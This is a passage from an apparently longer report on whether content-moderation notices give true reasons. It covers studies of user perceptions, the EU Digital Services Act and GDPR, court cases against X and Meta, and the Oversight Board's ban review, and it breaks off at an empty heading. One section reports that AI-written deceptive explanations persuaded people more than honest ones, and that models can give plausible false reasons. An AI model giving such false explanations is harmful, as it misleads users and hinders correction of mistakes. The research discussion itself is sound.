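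The severity of the punishment also affects whether users think enforcement is fair. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) had 200 American social media users rate the fairness of mock removals, each of which named the policy the post had broken. For sexist or racist posts, removal with a warning scored about 4.2 out of 5, and removal with a permanent ban about 3.7. For posts about terrorism, bans scored about 4.6 and warnings 4.2. Users evidently judged whether the punishment fitted the offence, and naming the policy didn't make a harsh punishment seem fair.

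Opinions of machines as moderators are mixed. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from AI than from a human. But *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) simulated a social network for two days and found that participants trusted moderation by AI less than moderation by other users. In Pan and colleagues' study, 51% of participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four decision-makers, and the most common explanation was that it has no beliefs or agenda of its own. They may have overestimated its impartiality, since three of the four models that Wang and Song tested missed more hate against women than against other groups.

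### Removal notices on Reddit

Users who have had a post removed may respond differently from bystanders. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again.

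Survey answers don't always predict behaviour, so Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine how explanations related to what users posted later and whether moderators removed it. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) summarises the study as finding that users who received explanations tended to post better in that community afterwards. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports that it made no significant difference whether a person or a bot supplied the explanation.

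These results are encouraging for supporters of explanations, but they are only correlations. Moderators may be more likely to explain removals to well-meaning newcomers, who would have improved anyway. Users who resent a removal may also forget that they received an explanation. Even if explanations do improve behaviour, true ones do not necessarily work better than false ones. A notice teaches a community's norms only if it describes them correctly, but even a false notice may make users more cautious, and so lead to fewer removals.

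*Who, Why, and How* (2026) covers far more cases, with 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. Its comparisons of writing style give little evidence that platforms can gain users' acceptance by phrasing notices well. The researchers made four of these comparisons, including one between an impersonal style and a direct and positive one, separately for each of five kinds of violation. Only one of the 20 results remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

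### What a specific reason adds

Gonçalves and colleagues varied the explanation for removing a post. They showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a post containing either hate speech or swearing, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a human with a local first name or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices mentioned only that the post broke the platform's rules, others added a link to the guidelines, and others gave the specific reason (hate speech or profanity).

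The table shows how the link and the specific reason changed people's ratings of the algorithm, compared with the bare notice. The figures are roughly points on a seven-point scale, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Rating | Link to guidelines | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.04 | 0.41* |
| Fairness of the outcome | −0.28* | −0.05 |
| Fairness of the procedure | −0.17 | 0.03 |
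| Legitimacy | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trust | −0.26* | −0.08 |

A specific reason made the algorithm seem more transparent, but not fairer, more legitimate or more trustworthy. A link to the guidelines, which many platforms send, did worse than the bare notice. The link's effect on outcome fairness disappeared when the moderator was human. This doesn't contradict the survey of Reddit users who had read their community's guidelines, because those users had chosen to read them, while a link gives users extra reading they didn't choose.

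The type of post the moderator removed mattered more than the content of the notice. People rated the outcome 0.92 points fairer when the post was hate speech than when it was swearing.

However, everybody in the experiment had seen the post and could tell what was wrong with it, so they learned almost nothing from the words "hate speech". A specific reason would be more informative for a mixed post like the supporter's, and might affect more than just perceived transparency.

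Tyler's framework also suggests that users should value a chance to respond. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment on automated moderation. Compared with offering no appeal, none of them made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Appeals may still be worth having because they correct mistakes, but a platform can't count on them to improve users' opinion of its moderation.

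### Empty reasons

In 1978, Ellen Langer and two other psychologists reported that people were more likely to grant a small favour if the request came with a reason, even an empty one, such as needing to make copies when asking to jump the queue for a photocopier. Researchers call these empty reasons "placebic". When the favour was bigger, an empty reason no longer helped but an informative one still did, as *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) notes.

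"We removed your post because it goes against our rules" is close to a placebic reason, one that gives no new information, because the user can already infer it from the removal. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues report a laboratory study of a program that recommends food, in which placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones. But the study had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

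A larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), gives clearer evidence of the effects and limits of empty explanations. It asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. After each practice question, one group received an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits. Another group received a useful explanation, such as that the person would live long and should therefore claim later to increase the monthly payments. A third group saw only the right answer.

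In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had received none. Yet the groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which group had learned more.

However, when all three groups rated the practice session as a whole, people given empty explanations were no more satisfied than people given none. Satisfaction rose with how well people had performed, which is another sign that people judge an explanation more by their results than by its content.

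Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier studies. In one on comment moderation, Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Liu found that a placebic explanation increased trust only when people thought it came from a human. Automated platforms may therefore benefit less from placebic explanations than the photocopier experiment suggests.

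### False reasons

A system that usually gives the right label but attaches a wrong reason is a harder case than one whose reasons are true but uninformative.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) came close to testing this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They asked people to judge whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help, and analysed answers from 286 of them. Each person saw one of three classifiers, which were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate. The classifier highlighted the words that had determined its label, highlighted random words, or gave no explanation. The table shows average trust in each version.

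| Classifier's accuracy | Real reasons | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on trust. For the most accurate classifier, people reported the same trust whether its reasons were real or random, and slightly more when it gave none. Random reasons led to less trust than real ones only with the mediocre classifier, perhaps because its mistakes made people pay attention to the reasons. If moderation works the same way, users are least likely to be bothered by bad reasons when labels are most accurate, which is the case this report is about.

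The researchers also recorded how often people switched from a correct judgement to the 97% classifier's wrong one. People switched 36% of the time with real reasons, 17% with random words and 6% with no explanation. These figures are uncertain because each version had only about 30 people, and the classifier normally made one mistake in 15 tweets, which gave each person roughly one opportunity to switch. But they suggest that the quality of the reasons affected people's behaviour even though it didn't affect their reported trust, and that good reasons for a wrong label can mislead people more than random words or no explanation.

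Random highlighting also looks like nonsense, whereas language models write false reasons that sound sensible. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) used GPT-3, an older model, to write deceptive explanations and collected 23,840 judgements from 1,192 people. The deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones did.

Explanations can mislead without any intention to deceive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge whether a language model's answers were correct, and measured

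False trust = wrong answers that people judged correct ÷ all answers that people judged correct.

Showing people the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them accept more of its answers. False trust was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave arguments both for and against it.

Removal notices nearly always give only the reasons for removal. A two-sided notice might read, "You quoted a slur to condemn it, which our rules allow. You also compared refugees to vermin, which our rules prohibit." The user could then check that the platform had considered the exception for condemning a slur. This might not help if a language model invented both statements, but the user would have another false statement to notice.

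Some evidence suggests that people can resist misleading explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. They gave some participants "bogus explanations", which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI made its predictions. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation. People tended to go with their own intuition, and most of them presumably have opinions about pop songs. Users also have opinions about their own posts, so they may resist bogus explanations of moderation decisions in the same way.

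None of these experiments gave false but plausible reasons to people whose posts a platform had correctly removed. Their reaction would probably depend on what the explanation got wrong. The supporter would probably be angry to be told they had used the slur, even though a bystander who hadn't read the post might believe it. Citing the wrong rule is an error that's harder to notice, because the supporter would have to look the rule up.

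We don't need an experiment to know that users can't tell from a notice alone whether its stated reason is the one the classifier acted on. Suppose one classifier removes the football post because of the vermin remark and another removes it because of the slur, but both platforms send the same notice, which correctly quotes the vermin remark. The supporter can't react differently to identical notices, so users' approval of them, however high, can't show which classifier the platform is running.

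Users could even find a true explanation less acceptable than a false one. The 2021 study of fake-news warnings describes an experiment by Kizilcec on automated grading, in which explaining the grading procedure raised trust, but adding the details of the calculation lowered it. The second platform might likewise lose trust by admitting that its classifier reacts to slurs. It would then score better in a survey of users if it concealed the fault.

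### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

User approval is therefore weak evidence of whether enforcement deserves trust. A supporter who shares the brother's opinion of refugees may reject a removal that is correct, honestly explained and required by the rules. Participants in Pan and colleagues' study similarly gave decision-makers lower ratings for disagreeing with them about posts that divided the public.

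Someone who holds the outcome view can treat explanations as reassurance. On this view, a platform should get its labels and penalties right and send whatever notice keeps users civil at the lowest cost. If a template improves behaviour as much as a carefully checked explanation, users who receive the template are no worse off.

Persuasive explanations also reassure users whose posts a platform has removed by mistake. Suppose 900 users lose posts wrongly and 300 of them would normally appeal. If more persuasive notices reduce that to 200, complaints from these users fall by a third while the system makes just as many mistakes. The platform may think it has improved, even though 100 more people have wrongly lost posts without objecting. For anyone who cares about outcomes, that is a harm of persuasive explanations and a reason not to use complaints or satisfaction to measure accuracy.

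On the reasons view, it is wrong in itself to win users' acceptance with a false reason. A surgeon who gets a patient to agree to an operation by inventing a diagnosis has wronged the patient, even if the operation was necessary for another reason. The false diagnosis makes the patient's agreement worthless. Likewise, a platform can't defend its authority by citing users' acceptance of its decisions if it misinformed them about the reasons.

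Many users, like the supporter, may have accepted the true reason as well, so the false one changed nothing for them and the wrong is less serious. But the platform doesn't know which users they are, and a supporter who would have disputed the true reason never gets the chance. The wrong is also less serious when an unfaithful notice quotes the vermin remark, since the supporter then accepts the removal for a reason that does justify it.

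Platforms could learn more by testing what users understand, as Shymanski and colleagues did, than by asking whether they are satisfied. After reading a notice, users could look at several new posts and predict separately which ones the rules allow and which ones the system would remove. If the classifier reacts to slurs even when the rules allow them, a notice that gives the slur as the reason for removal would help users predict what the system will remove next, but give them a false idea of the rules.

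## Whether the law accepts a right decision with a bad reason

If users can't tell from a notice whether its reason is true, the law might have to require platforms to give true reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act covers accuracy, reasons and complaints in separate articles, which differ in how they treat a correct removal with a bad reason. An example of such a removal is the one whose notice quotes the football post's vermin remark correctly but cites the platform's ban on threats of violence.

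### Three articles of the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. For automated systems, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". These indicators can expose a system that removes too many harmless posts. If a regulator checked a sample of removals against them, however, the football post would count as a success, because the wrong citation doesn't change the error rate. The report must also break removals down by type of violation, so this post would be counted under threats instead of hate, but a single misfiled post wouldn't be noticeable in the totals.

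Article 17 requires a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for each restriction. For a post that breaks the platform's own terms, the statement must give:

- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on
- whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision
- the contractual rule it relied on, and why the post is incompatible with that rule
- how the user can challenge the decision.

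The notice about threats fails the third requirement, because nobody can truthfully explain how a post without a threat breaks a ban on threats.

An unfaithful reason is harder to catch. Suppose the classifier reacted to the slur, but the notice quotes the vermin remark and correctly cites the hate rule. The platform has arguably still breached Article 17, because it must give the facts it "relied on", and it relied on the slur. Yet the notice looks correct, and the supporter would learn from the statement about automation only that software was involved, not which words it reacted to.

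Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software. The supporter could truthfully write, "I didn't threaten anyone," but the platform has to restore a post only if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to consider that the post is neither illegal nor incompatible with its terms. This test covers all the terms, so the reviewer may keep the post down under the hate rule. The platform must still give the supporter a reasoned answer, where it can correct the citation. Under *Chenery*, an American agency in the same position would normally have to decide again.

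Article 20 also requires a platform to reverse a measure that the user's conduct does not warrant. Suppose the platform closes accounts for threats but only removes posts for hate. If it mistakes the supporter's hateful post for a threat, it wrongly closes the account. A successful complaint should then restore the account while the post stays down.

So the Act contains something of all three views. Article 15 measures outcomes, and Article 17 demands reasons. The reversal test in Article 20 resembles the Reddit audit, since it accepts any removal that the written terms support. The duties also differ by size of company. Articles 15 and 20 generally exempt small firms, but Article 17 doesn't, so a small forum in the EU owes its users reasons although it need not publish an error rate. (Nobody owes a statement of reasons for removing deceptive bulk advertising, which spares platforms from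 writing to spammers.)

### What the reported accuracy figures reveal

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports that eight large social media platforms filed on the EU's new standard templates, covering the second half of 2025. Five of the platforms reported these figures for their automated moderation, given here in per cent:

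| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |

YouTube's system was 98.9% accurate and caught about one violation in 670. If these figures describe the same posts, roughly 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and a system that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate.

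Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same posts under the standard definitions. A system with 94% precision and 95% recall would be wrong about at most 10% or 11% of posts, even if every post in the test was either a violation or flagged as one. An accuracy of 84% means it was wrong about 16%. Snapchat may have calculated the figures on different samples or defined accuracy in its own way.

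Article 15 obliges platforms to publish figures but doesn't make those figures comparable, which should worry anyone who thinks accurate outcomes are enough. The templates ask for results in each official EU language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### How specific the submitted reasons are

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. The database leaves out the moderated posts to protect privacy. Researchers can measure how specific and consistent the reasons are, but without the posts they usually can't check whether a reason is true.

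For *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) read one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. The database has a required field for explaining why the content breaks the rule, yet 18 of the 25 statements gave no such explanation in any free text. On a stricter reading, the number was 24. The one statement that gave an explanation under both readings was about a browser extension, and it named two permissions that the extension requested but didn't use. The sample is tiny, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

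A few of the statements were visibly defective. One had the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts relied on. Another listed five possible reasons, and its keyword indicated that the content was not in German, although the statement recorded the language as German. That is about as close as the database comes to showing a false fact, and only because the statement contradicted itself. When Brandes rewrote an invented decision record to report a split vote as unanimous, the altered record passed every automatic check.

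The database may also encourage vague answers. Each statement must put the decision in one of 17 categories, 14 for kinds of harm and three for everything else. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law. One of the three leftover categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its official subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which also belong under other headings. A platform that removes a post for nudity can therefore choose between two true descriptions, with no guidance on which to prefer. Some decisions fit none of the 14 harms. A marketplace that suspends a seller for not verifying an address has to pick an unsuitable harm or the leftover category.

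Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the written policies of 31 services into the categories. It put 21.4% of its assignments in that leftover category, more than in any other, even though legal risk could not have influenced it. This is weak evidence that the form is to blame, because only about 30% of the model's assignments in a test sample matched those of the one human annotator, and its assignments to the leftover category were among the least reliable. The overlap in the official subcategories is better evidence, because anyone can check it.

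So the football notice's category in the database may be vague without being wrong. But Article 17 also requires the platform to cite the actual rule it relied on. Platforms write those rules themselves, so one that cites its ban on threats when it means its ban on hate can't use the database form as an excuse.

The database is inconsistent about automation too. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements with the platforms' own reports for the same six months. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described this mismatch. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it often acted almost instantly.

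Even the number of decisions can differ between a platform's own report and the database. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, excluding ads, but the database contains about 170,000. For Facebook, the two sources agreed to within about 7%. YouTube may be counting in two different ways, but a regulator would need to account for the other 29.8 million actions before drawing a random sample of YouTube's reasons.

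### A user who sued over missing reasons

In October 2023, the Dutch legal academic Danny Mekić posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software associated the post with child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X did not tell him about the restriction, but other users told him they could no longer find him in searches.

When Mekić sued, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) examined three messages that X said had met its duty to give reasons. The first was an automatic reply saying that a specialist would review his request. The second, which X couldn't show he had received, was far too general. In the third, which arrived three months after the restriction, X identified the post and admitted that it broke no rule, but didn't explain how to challenge the decision. The court held that X had breached Article 17. It also rejected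 the argument that X was too big to write to everyone, since the Act requires more of large platforms.

The court gave Mekić almost no remedy for that breach. It refused to declare X's conduct unlawful on this ground, because Mekić now knew the reason and had claimed no harm from not knowing it earlier. It also refused to order a new statement, because X had since supplied the information. The judge added that Mekić no longer needed to be told of his right to go to court, since he had already gone.

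Mekić won $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days when X restricted his account. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* describes this as the first award of damages under the Act, but the court awarded the money for breach of contract. X had no valid ground for restricting him, and its terms were unfair to consumers because they let it withdraw the paid service at any time for any reason. A platform that removes a post for breaking a fair rule has probably kept its side of the contract, however bad its notice, so the football supporter would have a weaker case than Mekić and might not get damages.

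A German court found that Meta had abused its dominant position by blocking an association's account without a clear and immediate justification, according to CAIDP's *National Court Decision on Facebook*. The ban on abusing dominance applies only to dominant companies. The case also concerned a missing explanation, so it does not settle how a court would treat a platform that promptly gave a clear but false one.

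Regulators could act where individual users have little reason to sue. The 2025 complaint by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte about Facebook's reasons argues that generic justifications can't satisfy Article 17, because users need the exact reason to decide whether to change their behaviour or challenge the decision. The European Commission's closest action so far appears to have come on 30 November, when it made Meta's promises about how Facebook and Instagram handle reports and complaints binding (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will get a text box to explain an appeal and can attach up to three files. The supporter could use the box to point out that the post contains no threat. The reported promises don't cover the quality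 of Meta's own explanations.

### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some users a separate right that comes closer to requiring a faithful reason. They can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes certain automated decisions about them.

In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a customer a contract (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand the decision and challenge it. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), requires the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

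Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the court ruled a company can't satisfy this requirement with a formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the platform sent the football supporter the thousands of numbers that make up its classifier, the reply would be true and complete, but the supporter still wouldn't know which words had affected the decision.

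The court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The engineer's test described earlier provides this information for the football post. The post would have stayed up without the slur, but the classifier would still have removed it without the vermin remark about refugees. A notice giving that remark as the reason would contradict the test result. Of the rights discussed here, only this one is likely to reveal an unfaithful reason that is also a good one.

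The rule covers a removal only if the decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. An account's posts will normally be personal data, so most cases depend on the other two conditions. Closing the account of a trader who lives off her online sales would probably be significant enough, but removing one comment about football probably wouldn't. The rule doesn't apply if a moderator really considers the case. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated an automated score as a decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply if a moderator approves whatever the classifier flags.

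Courts have applied these rules to moderation. Pinsent Masons reports that, in a second case Mekić brought against X, an Amsterdam court ordered X to explain the automated decision to restrict him, including the factors it had considered. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Belgian court went further and held that Meta's automated sanctions, including a hidden restriction on a user's reach, were unlawful because Meta had not met the GDPR's conditions for automated decisions. One condition was to tell users that it made such decisions, and a mention of "automated processing" in the privacy policy didn't meet it.

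Of these cases, that ruling comes closest to condemning a sanction for how the platform reached it, but the fault was the absence of safeguards and information. If a platform offered both and then sent a false reason, it would breach its duty to explain, but that breach alone wouldn't mean it had no right to make the decision.

The GDPR also gives people a broader right of access to their personal data, which doesn't depend on how a decision was made. X blacked out much of its internal moderation notes on Mekić, claiming trade secrets. In April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and largely rejected that defence, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, but found no good reason to hide labels such as "not suitable for work", because X couldn't show how revealing them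 to this user would help anyone evade its systems. A user with access to such labels can compare them with the reason in the notice. If the platform labelled the football post a "slur" in its notes but called it a "threat" in its notice, the supporter has evidence of a false reason without having to understand the classifier.

### The position in the United States

American users generally have no comparable rights against a private platform. *Chenery* binds government agencies, and no general federal law requires a company to explain why it removed a post.

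Federal law also makes it hard to sue over the removal itself. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that remove material "in good faith" because they consider it objectionable. A deliberately invented reason might be evidence of bad faith, but courts have often dismissed these lawsuits under a different part of the section, which doesn't require good faith.

In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws that, among other things, require large platforms to give users an individual explanation when they remove a post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts and told them to consider whether the duty to explain would unduly burden the platforms' own expression. Platforms in the United States can object that being made to give reasons violates their freedom of speech, in addition to the usual objection in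 Europe that explaining every removal costs too much.

### What a false reason entitles a user to

None of these laws requires a platform to restore a post it was right to remove just because it gave a faulty reason. The supporter whose notice cites the ban on threats can complain under Article 20 and should receive a reasoned answer, ideally one that cites the right rule. If the false reason led to a harsher penalty, the platform should lift the extra penalty. A certified out-of-court body could also hear the dispute. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre decides for the user by default when a platform fails to send it the content, but such decisions don't bind the platform.

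The Act also lets users claim compensation for loss caused by a breach, and a false reason can itself cause loss. If a teacher's employer sees a notice that wrongly mentions child sexual exploitation, the teacher may lose her job, even if her post did break a rule against spam. She could then point to the harm that Mekić didn't claim.

Most users who receive a notice with a false explanation have no measurable financial loss, and few will go to court just to have the explanation corrected. On the Amsterdam court's reasoning, a platform can also remedy the breach by giving a proper explanation after a user sues. Enforcement is therefore left to regulators, who can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the Act without having to find a user who was harmed. But they would have to compare the notices with the posts they describe, and the public database contains only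 the notices.

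## Whether mistakes can be found and corrected without sound reasons

A user who wrote a post already has both the post and the notice describing it, while a regulator would have to obtain both to compare them. Platforms therefore depend partly on users to point out mistakes. For this to work, the user has to know which fact or rule to dispute, and someone at the platform has to be able to check the objection.

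### One mistaken ban with three different notices

Suppose the football supporter's sister sells second-hand shirts through the platform. Scammers copy her photograph of an old away shirt and use it in 14 fake listings. A classifier detects the same photograph in her listing, wrongly labels her a scammer and closes her account.

One possible notice reads: "Your listing of 3 March uses a photograph from 14 fraudulent listings. Our fraud rule forbids advertising goods you do not have." The seller can tell at once that the fraudulent listings copied her photograph. She sends the original file, which is older than those listings, and a new picture of the shirt. The reviewer compares the dates and reopens her account. The platform also learns that its classifier ignores who posted a photograph first, a flaw that will affect other sellers.

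If the notice says only that her account "doesn't follow our rules", she has to guess why. She remembers a buyer who complained about a late parcel in January, so she writes a careful appeal about the postal delay. The reviewer finds the matching photograph in her file, sees nothing in the appeal to explain it and upholds the ban. That decision is reasonable given what the reviewer has seen, but she had evidence on her computer that would have cleared her and didn't know to send it.

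Now suppose the notice is specific but false: "On 5 March you asked a buyer to pay outside the platform." The reviewer can see that the message asked for the buyer's shirt size. If the reviewer considers only the stated reason, the seller gets her account back, although nobody has discovered the fault in the classifier. If the reviewer may uphold the ban on any ground, as EU complaint rules allow, the reviewer will probably keep the account closed because of the photograph. The seller will have used her appeal to disprove an accusation that had nothing to do with the ban. A rule like the one in *Chenery* would make the platform decide again and tell her about the photograph, which she could then explain.

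A false reason can also lead a reviewer to reverse a correct ban. If one of the real scammers receives the same notice about payments, they can disprove it just as easily, and a reviewer who considers only the stated reason will then reopen a fraudulent account. Wrong reasons should therefore matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes.

### What Meta told the people it banned

Many people whose accounts Meta closed in 2025 and 2026 say the notices didn't make clear what they had done wrong. In July 2025, a children's intensive-care nurse in California was told that her Instagram account "doesn't follow our community standards on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity", according to a television report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The message she quoted cited a rule but didn't identify a post, so she could deny the accusation but couldn't show that the picture Meta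 meant was innocent.

In a comment in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, a user similarly objects that Meta does not identify the post or message that led it to disable an account, and that the appeal form has no space for a written answer. With that form, the sister could not have explained the photograph even if she had guessed it was the problem.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells two cases that the New York Times reported. In one, Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. According to Notebookcheck, it never told her which post was the problem. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

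Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. If the hackers posted forbidden material, Meta labeled it correctly but was wrong about who posted it. A notice identifying the post and its time would have let Rodney check it against her own activity.

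Meta disputes that any of this shows a wider failure. It told the BBC, whose report was reposted by RTC 89 FM, that it was not aware of a spike in mistaken suspensions. The Art Newspaper (2026) reports that Meta admitted a "technical error" had led it to delete some Facebook Groups in the summer of 2025, but denied broader problems with its moderation. After the New York Times published its report, a Meta spokesman said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. He added that Meta's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

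If those figures are right, they are a good argument for using the new tools. But we can't tell from "13% fewer" how many mistakes there are, since it could mean a fall from 100 to 87 or from 100,000 to 87,000. The reduction also doesn't help the people in the remaining 87% of cases get their accounts back.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors to enforce its rules and deploy more advanced AI over the next few years. It promised that people would keep "a key role" in its riskiest decisions, including appeals against account closures. Constantin reports that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who handled such cases.

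Nearly all the users in these reports say that Meta was wrong to ban them. People whom Meta banned correctly, but for a false reason, have little to gain from talking to a newspaper, so we can't estimate their number from press coverage. The coverage does suggest that vague reasons make wrong bans harder to correct, though dramatic cases are more likely to be reported. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children, and many of those removals were presumably right.

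### The Oversight Board on a correct ban

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) was the Board's first review of a permanent ban, and Meta had referred the case itself. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that these were credible threats and that Meta was right to close the account, but it had serious concerns about due process.

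Meta can close an account in two ways. Ordinary violations may result in "strikes", which expire after a year, and an account with enough strikes will be closed. A violation that Meta considers "egregious" can lead to immediate closure. The Board found the difference hard to follow. Meta stated on one page that a 30-day restriction could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten. Reviewers also had no clear framework for deciding which safety risks were egregious, so two reviewers could judge the same facts differently.

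Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly. It acted after the journalist complained to Meta employees she happened to know. The Board noted that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse. The Board also thought the delay was unfair to the account holder, because earlier action might have given him more chances to understand the rules and change his behaviour.

But he had received some warnings. Meta had blocked him ten times from broadcasting live, and it said each violation would have come with a message linking to the relevant policy. The Board also had no statement from him. Its decision therefore supports the point that a correct ban can follow an unfair process, but it doesn't show what happens when a correct ban comes with a false reason.

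More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters did not understand why Meta had banned them, or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to write. Some commenters may have broken the rules, but they could still truthfully complain that they did not know which rule they had broken.

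The Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. Several of them would have helped the sister:

- A notice should name the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal.
- Users should still be able to see the reasons and their past violations after losing an account.
- Platforms should disclose the role of automation.
- Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision is wrong. The Board also suggests tags for exceptions, such as "it's satire".

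The tags would suit someone who quoted a slur to condemn it. But the Board's list of what a notice should contain leaves out the facts, even though the Board asks for "detailed reasons". The sister might learn that she had broken the fraud rule without being told about the photograph.

In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a commentary on the case, Board member McConnell writes that many bans are both "inexplicable" and "unexplained". The Board cannot yet take appeals from the banned users because this case was only a pilot.

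Language models could make the missing explanations easier to write. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published after Meta's announcement in March, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of better explanations and fewer wrongful removals. They also warned of bias and hallucinations, and asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results. In October, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced new research on using language models in moderation, which will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The Board asked the public how platforms should prevent hallucinations, when they should send cases to human reviewers, and how they should handle appeals and audits.

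### What the rate of successful appeals measures

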